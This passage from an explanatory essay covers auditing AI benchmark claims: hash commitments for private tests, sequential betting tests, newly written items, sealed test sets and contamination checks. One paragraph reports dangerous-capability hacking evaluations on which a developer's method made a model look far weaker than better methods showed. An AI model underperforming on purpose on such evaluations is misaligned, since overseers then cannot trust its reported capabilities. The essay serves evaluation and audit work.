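A stronger objection is that outsiders can't check the private tests. CAISI had not yet published a detailed description of PortBench, so readers could not judge whether its tasks were sound or its grader fair. They had to trust a US agency's comparison of American and Chinese models. CAISI could partly answer this objection by publishing hash commitments to the test items now and releasing the items when it retires the test. ARC-AGI-2 gives some independent support, because another organization wrote it.

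Developers could do the same by naming their benchmarks before they test a new model. If a benchmark on the list has no published score, readers can count it as zero, just as an auditor counts a missing ballot against the reported winner.

Developers have an incentive to report low scores on tests of dangerous skills. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes hacking tests on which Meta's method made its model look weak. Other researchers used a better method and raised the score on one set of tests from 5% to 100%. An exact re-run of Meta's method would have confirmed the 5%. To support a claim that a model lacks a skill, an evaluator has to try to improve on the developer's method.

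### Auditing with newly written items

The direct way to check for memorized answers is to test the model on new items from the same source. In the worked example, the claim would then be that the model would solve more than 75% of all the items the same writers could produce in the same way. This is a claim about generalized accuracy, not benchmark accuracy.

When the supply of items is unlimited, drawing a correct answer doesn't leave fewer for later draws. The betting test therefore works as it does for sampling with replacement, with the same 5% limit on wrong confirmations, except that the auditor needs a new item for every draw. A comparison audit isn't possible because the developer has no records for new items. The table gives approximate numbers of items, assuming the best fixed bet for each true score.

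| True score | Items from a fixed list of 500 | Newly written items |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 235 | 430 |
| 78% | 355 | 1,200 |
| 76% | 480 | 11,000 |

With a fixed list, even a very close case ends after 500 items, but with new items there is no full re-run to settle the matter or replace a false score. The auditor therefore needs a second running measure to bet on wrong answers. Each item multiplies this measure by 1 + λ(0.75 − X), where X is the outcome and the bet λ is between 0 and 4. If the measure reaches 20, the auditor declares the claim false. A true claim has at most a 5% chance of being rejected this way. If the model would really solve 70% of such items, rejecting the claim takes about 470 items.

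The money may run out before either measure reaches 20. The auditor then has to report that the claim is unresolved and give the confidence sequence for the true score. Such an audit still limits the chance of confirming a false claim, but it has no guaranteed way to correct one, so it is no longer a risk-limiting audit under the definition used for elections.

That limit also depends on how people write the items. The writers must not see results during the audit, or they could drift toward topics the model does badly or well on. If they write items in groups, such as ten questions about one document, the outcomes within a group may be correlated. The auditor should then enter each group's average as a single outcome, which requires more items.

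A lower score on new items doesn't prove contamination, because the new items may be harder. Chance is unlikely to explain a large drop, since a model that would solve 75% of all such items has only about a 0.5% chance of getting 80% or more on a random set of 500. To check whether difficulty explains the drop, the auditor can run both sets on an older model whose training ended before either set existed. If that model also scores 5 points lower on the new items, difficulty is the likelier cause.

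New items can also be compromised, because keeping items private stops only leaks of the items themselves, as Angulo and colleagues point out. A private medical test based on published case reports is compromised if the model trained on those reports, and a forecasting question is compromised if the event happened before the training data ended. A new word problem may follow such a familiar pattern that the model can skip the intended reasoning. Item writers can combine several sources in one item, use events after the training cutoff, and compare scores before and after changing names and numbers.

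Benchmark authors could avoid the unlimited population by, for example, writing 1,500 items at once, publishing 500 chosen at random and sealing the other 1,000. The two sets would differ in difficulty only by chance, and the sealed set would be a finite list, so a full re-run would be possible again. Confirming that a model with a true score of 80% exceeds 75% on the sealed set would take about 300 items. If the model runs on the developer's servers, each audit exposes the items it uses, so the sealed set would last for three or four audits.
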